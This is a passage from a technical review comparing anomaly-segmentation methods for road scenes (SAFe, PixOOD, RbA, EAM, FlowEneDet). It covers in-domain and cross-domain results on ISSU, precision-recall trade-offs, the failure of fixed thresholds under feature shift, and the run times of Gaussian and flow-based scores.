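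Tuning the encoder on Cityscapes had mixed effects. With Swin-L as the encoder, FlowCLAS's AP on Lost and Found fell from 84.5% to 69.5%, but its FPR95 improved from 12.2% to 5.6%. On Road Anomaly, both measures improved slightly. Lee and colleagues see a risk that tuning overfits the encoder to the narrow range of Cityscapes scenes. Overfitting would explain the lower AP but not the better FPR95.

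Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of score, even when the features come from the same family of encoders. Shoeb and colleagues trained a segmenter on a DINOv2 encoder and scored pixels by their highest class score, which gave an AP of 42.7% on ObstacleTrack. PixOOD, which also uses DINOv2 and no proxy anomalies, reached 88.9%. With COCO images as proxies and softmax entropy as the score, Shoeb and colleagues' segmenter reached 81.5%.

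The best score does not have to be a density. The likelihood-ratio method of Nayal and colleagues reaches an AP of 88.3% on ObstacleTrack with Gaussian mixtures and 94.4% with its linear classifier. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026) uses an evidential segmenter instead of a density. With 19 classes, its uncertainty is 19 divided by the sum of 19 and the total evidence, so a pixel with no evidence scores 1. The paper reports better results than comparable baselines on most measures, but the best training loss differs between DeepLabv3+ and SegFormer.

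A more direct test would be to fit the early class-conditional Gaussians to SAFe's DINOv3 features and score them without masks. If the Gaussians were nearly as accurate as the flows, most of the rise in accuracy since 2019 would be due to the encoder.

### Familiar and unfamiliar roads

ISSU, the dataset of cluttered Indian roads, allows a more controlled test of how a change of location affects detectors. Delić and colleagues compare detectors trained on ISSU's own images (in-domain) with the same detectors trained on Cityscapes (cross-domain). The obstacle columns exclude everything beside the road. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

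| Method and training images | Obstacles, stills | Obstacles, clips | Anomalies, stills | Anomalies, clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe, ISSU | 95.8 / 1.5 | 87.4 / 4.4 | 58.8 / 17.7 | 54.2 / 19.0 |
| SAFe, Cityscapes | 93.8 / 1.7 | 85.8 / 4.8 | 32.1 / 16.9 | 28.7 / 20.4 |
| PixOOD, ISSU | 93.1 / 4.3 | 83.1 / 10.1 | 20.3 / 39.4 | 6.2 / 56.5 |
| PixOOD, Cityscapes | 92.3 / 5.1 | 84.3 / 10.8 | 11.4 / 73.7 | 4.8 / 80.7 |
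| RbA, ISSU | 95.8 / 1.7 | 57.2 / 33.7 | 79.1 / 3.9 | 37.7 / 29.4 |
| RbA, Cityscapes | 76.1 / 68.9 | 37.9 / 87.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 24.6 / 91.6 |
| EAM, ISSU | 95.6 / 1.6 | 62.1 / 96.2 | 76.8 / 4.2 | 38.7 / 91.4 |
| EAM, Cityscapes | 61.4 / 93.4 | 43.0 / 98.3 | 54.5 / 95.4 | 35.6 / 96.4 |

(RbA's 3.9% FPR95 on stills is far below the 73.4% that Laskar and colleagues measured without outlier data, so this version probably learned from proxy anomalies.)

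SAFe has the best AP on road obstacles throughout, though RbA ties it on stills after training on ISSU. When trained on Cityscapes instead, SAFe loses only about two points, while RbA loses nearly 20. PixOOD is about as stable as SAFe. It has no flow but also scores vectors from a frozen encoder, which suggests that the encoder accounts for much of this stability.

The results are much worse when the evaluation also covers everything beside the road. In-domain, SAFe's AP on stills is 20 points below RbA's. Training on Cityscapes instead lowers SAFe's AP from 58.8% to 32.1% but hardly changes its FPR95. This change must therefore have added false alarms mainly among the highest scores. These false alarms are probably beside the road, because the results on the road surface barely changed.

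In in-domain tests, AP on road obstacles drops by more than 30 points for RbA and EAM between the stills and the clips from the cheaper camera, compared with 8 for SAFe and 10 for PixOOD. After training on ISSU, SAFe also has the best AP for all anomalies on the clips, 15 points ahead of EAM. Besides the change of camera, anomalies are rarer in the clips, which also lowers AP.

#### Higher AP but more false alarms

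On stills, in the cross-domain results for all anomalies, RbA has the higher AP (56.4% against 32.1%) and SAFe has the lower FPR95 (16.9% against 80.7%). About 22,000 of every million pixels in these images are anomalous. To catch 95% of them, RbA also flags about 789,000 normal pixels and SAFe about 165,000. Precision is then 2.6% for RbA, hardly better than chance, and 11% for SAFe.

RbA must be much more precise at lower recall to reach its higher AP. Two invented precision curves reproduce the pattern:

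- If precision is 90% until the detector has found 60% of the anomalous pixels and 4% after that, AP is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 4 = 55.6%.
- If precision falls steadily from 53% to 11%, AP is the average of the two, 32%.

A detector with the first curve is better for raising a few reliable alarms. One with the second curve loses less precision when it has to find nearly every anomaly, but it then still flags 17% of the normal pixels, which is far too many for driving.

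#### Accuracy on the known classes

SAFe can also predict the known classes. Each of its three flows picks the most probable class by Bayes' rule, and SAFe takes the majority vote. Its predictions score lower than those of Mask2Former detectors. The table gives the average overlap score on ISSU stills, first for the class predictions alone and then after each detector flags 5% of the normal pixels as anomalous.

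| Method | Trained on ISSU | With 5% flagged | Trained on Cityscapes | With 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 64.5% | 45.6% | 52.7% | 41.9% |
| PixOOD | 65.8% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 52.8% |
| RbA | 72.9% | 66.5% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| EAM | 73.8% | 67.6% | 66.8% | 63.4% |

In-domain, flagging lowers SAFe's score by 19 points and the others' by only 5 to 6, although all of them flag the same share of normal pixels. The score weights each class equally, so SAFe's false alarms probably fall more often on classes that cover little of the image. Missed anomalies also lower the score, but they are unlikely to explain the difference, because PixOOD has a much lower AP and loses only 5 points.

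Poles and traffic signs are likely candidates for false alarms, because neither SAFe's training features nor its text prompts cover them well. A vehicle could use a separate segmenter for class predictions, but the false alarms on small classes would remain.

### Why a fixed threshold fails in a new place

A different town, snowfall or a new camera can change the features of every pixel, including ordinary road. Suppose road features still have the same covariance but their mean moves by a Mahalanobis distance m. The expected squared distance from the old road mean then rises from d to

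d + m²

The average NLL rises by m²/2, so ordinary road looks less probable even though it contains nothing unknown.

Small shifts in many features add up. If the mean moves by half a standard deviation in each of d independent features, m² is d/4. The next table gives the share of new road vectors above the threshold that 5% of familiar road vectors exceed.

| Movement of the mean in every feature | 32 features | 256 features |
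|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 8% | 18% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 25% | 82% |
| 1 standard deviation | 91% | practically all |

A longer feature vector makes the threshold more fragile, because m² grows in proportion to the number of features, while the ordinary spread of the squared distance grows only with the square root of that number.

AP and FPR95 don't change when all scores rise by the same amount, so they can't reveal this problem. SAFe's cross-domain FPR95 of 16.9% applies to a threshold set on labelled Indian images. A vehicle that kept its threshold from Germany could have a very different false positive rate, which Delić and colleagues don't report.

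The closest evidence comes from Gudovskiy and colleagues, who added artificial snow to Cityscapes images. They counted flagged pixels as an extra class and measured overlap on the known classes. For DeepLabv3+ without a detector, overlap fell from 81.0% on clear images to 15.4% in snow. Adding the standardized class score raised overlap to 84.4% on clear images but lowered it to 12.6% in snow. The score's training statistics may no longer fit the snowy images, although the segmenter's own errors also contribute. With FlowEneDet, overlap in snow was 18.9%. SegFormer's overlap in snow was higher, at 35.8% alone and 51.5% with FlowEneDet.

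Setting a new threshold from unlabelled local images would correct for a shift that affects all pixel scores equally. Anomalies are usually too rare to have much effect on the threshold. A new threshold would not help if walls and shopfronts moved further from the training data than obstacles did, because this changes the order of the scores.

### Run times of Gaussian and flow scores

In 2020, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk timed several scores, but not a normalizing flow, on the same image and network. Softmax confidence took 1.52 seconds, ODIN 19.63, dropout sampling 33.48 and the Mahalanobis distance 72.54.

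That result is due more to the implementation than to Gaussians in general. With 256 features and 19 full covariance matrices, scoring every pixel of a 1,024 × 2,048 image takes about 2.6 trillion multiplications. Scoring a stride-16 map takes about 10 billion, 256 times fewer. Mukhoti and colleagues later found that their Gaussians added no noticeable delay, and GMMSeg slowed its segmenter by about 6%.

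The time a flow adds depends on what it models. FlowEneDet's energy-only version adds about 4 milliseconds to DeepLabv3+ and 52 to SegFormer. The version that also takes 32 feature values as input adds 11 milliseconds to DeepLabv3+ and 85 to SegFormer. For its ObstacleTrack result, FlowEneDet also averages scores over three image sizes, which lowers the speed with SegFormer to 0.9 images per second.

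SAFe's flows are much larger, averaging 86 million parameters, and each flow evaluates every location once per class. Each evaluation takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, about 80 times as many as a full-covariance Gaussian with 1,024 features needs. The encoders and flows together take about 1.9 of SAFe's 7.7 seconds per image, but Delić and colleagues don't report a separate time for the flows and didn't time Gaussians on the same features.
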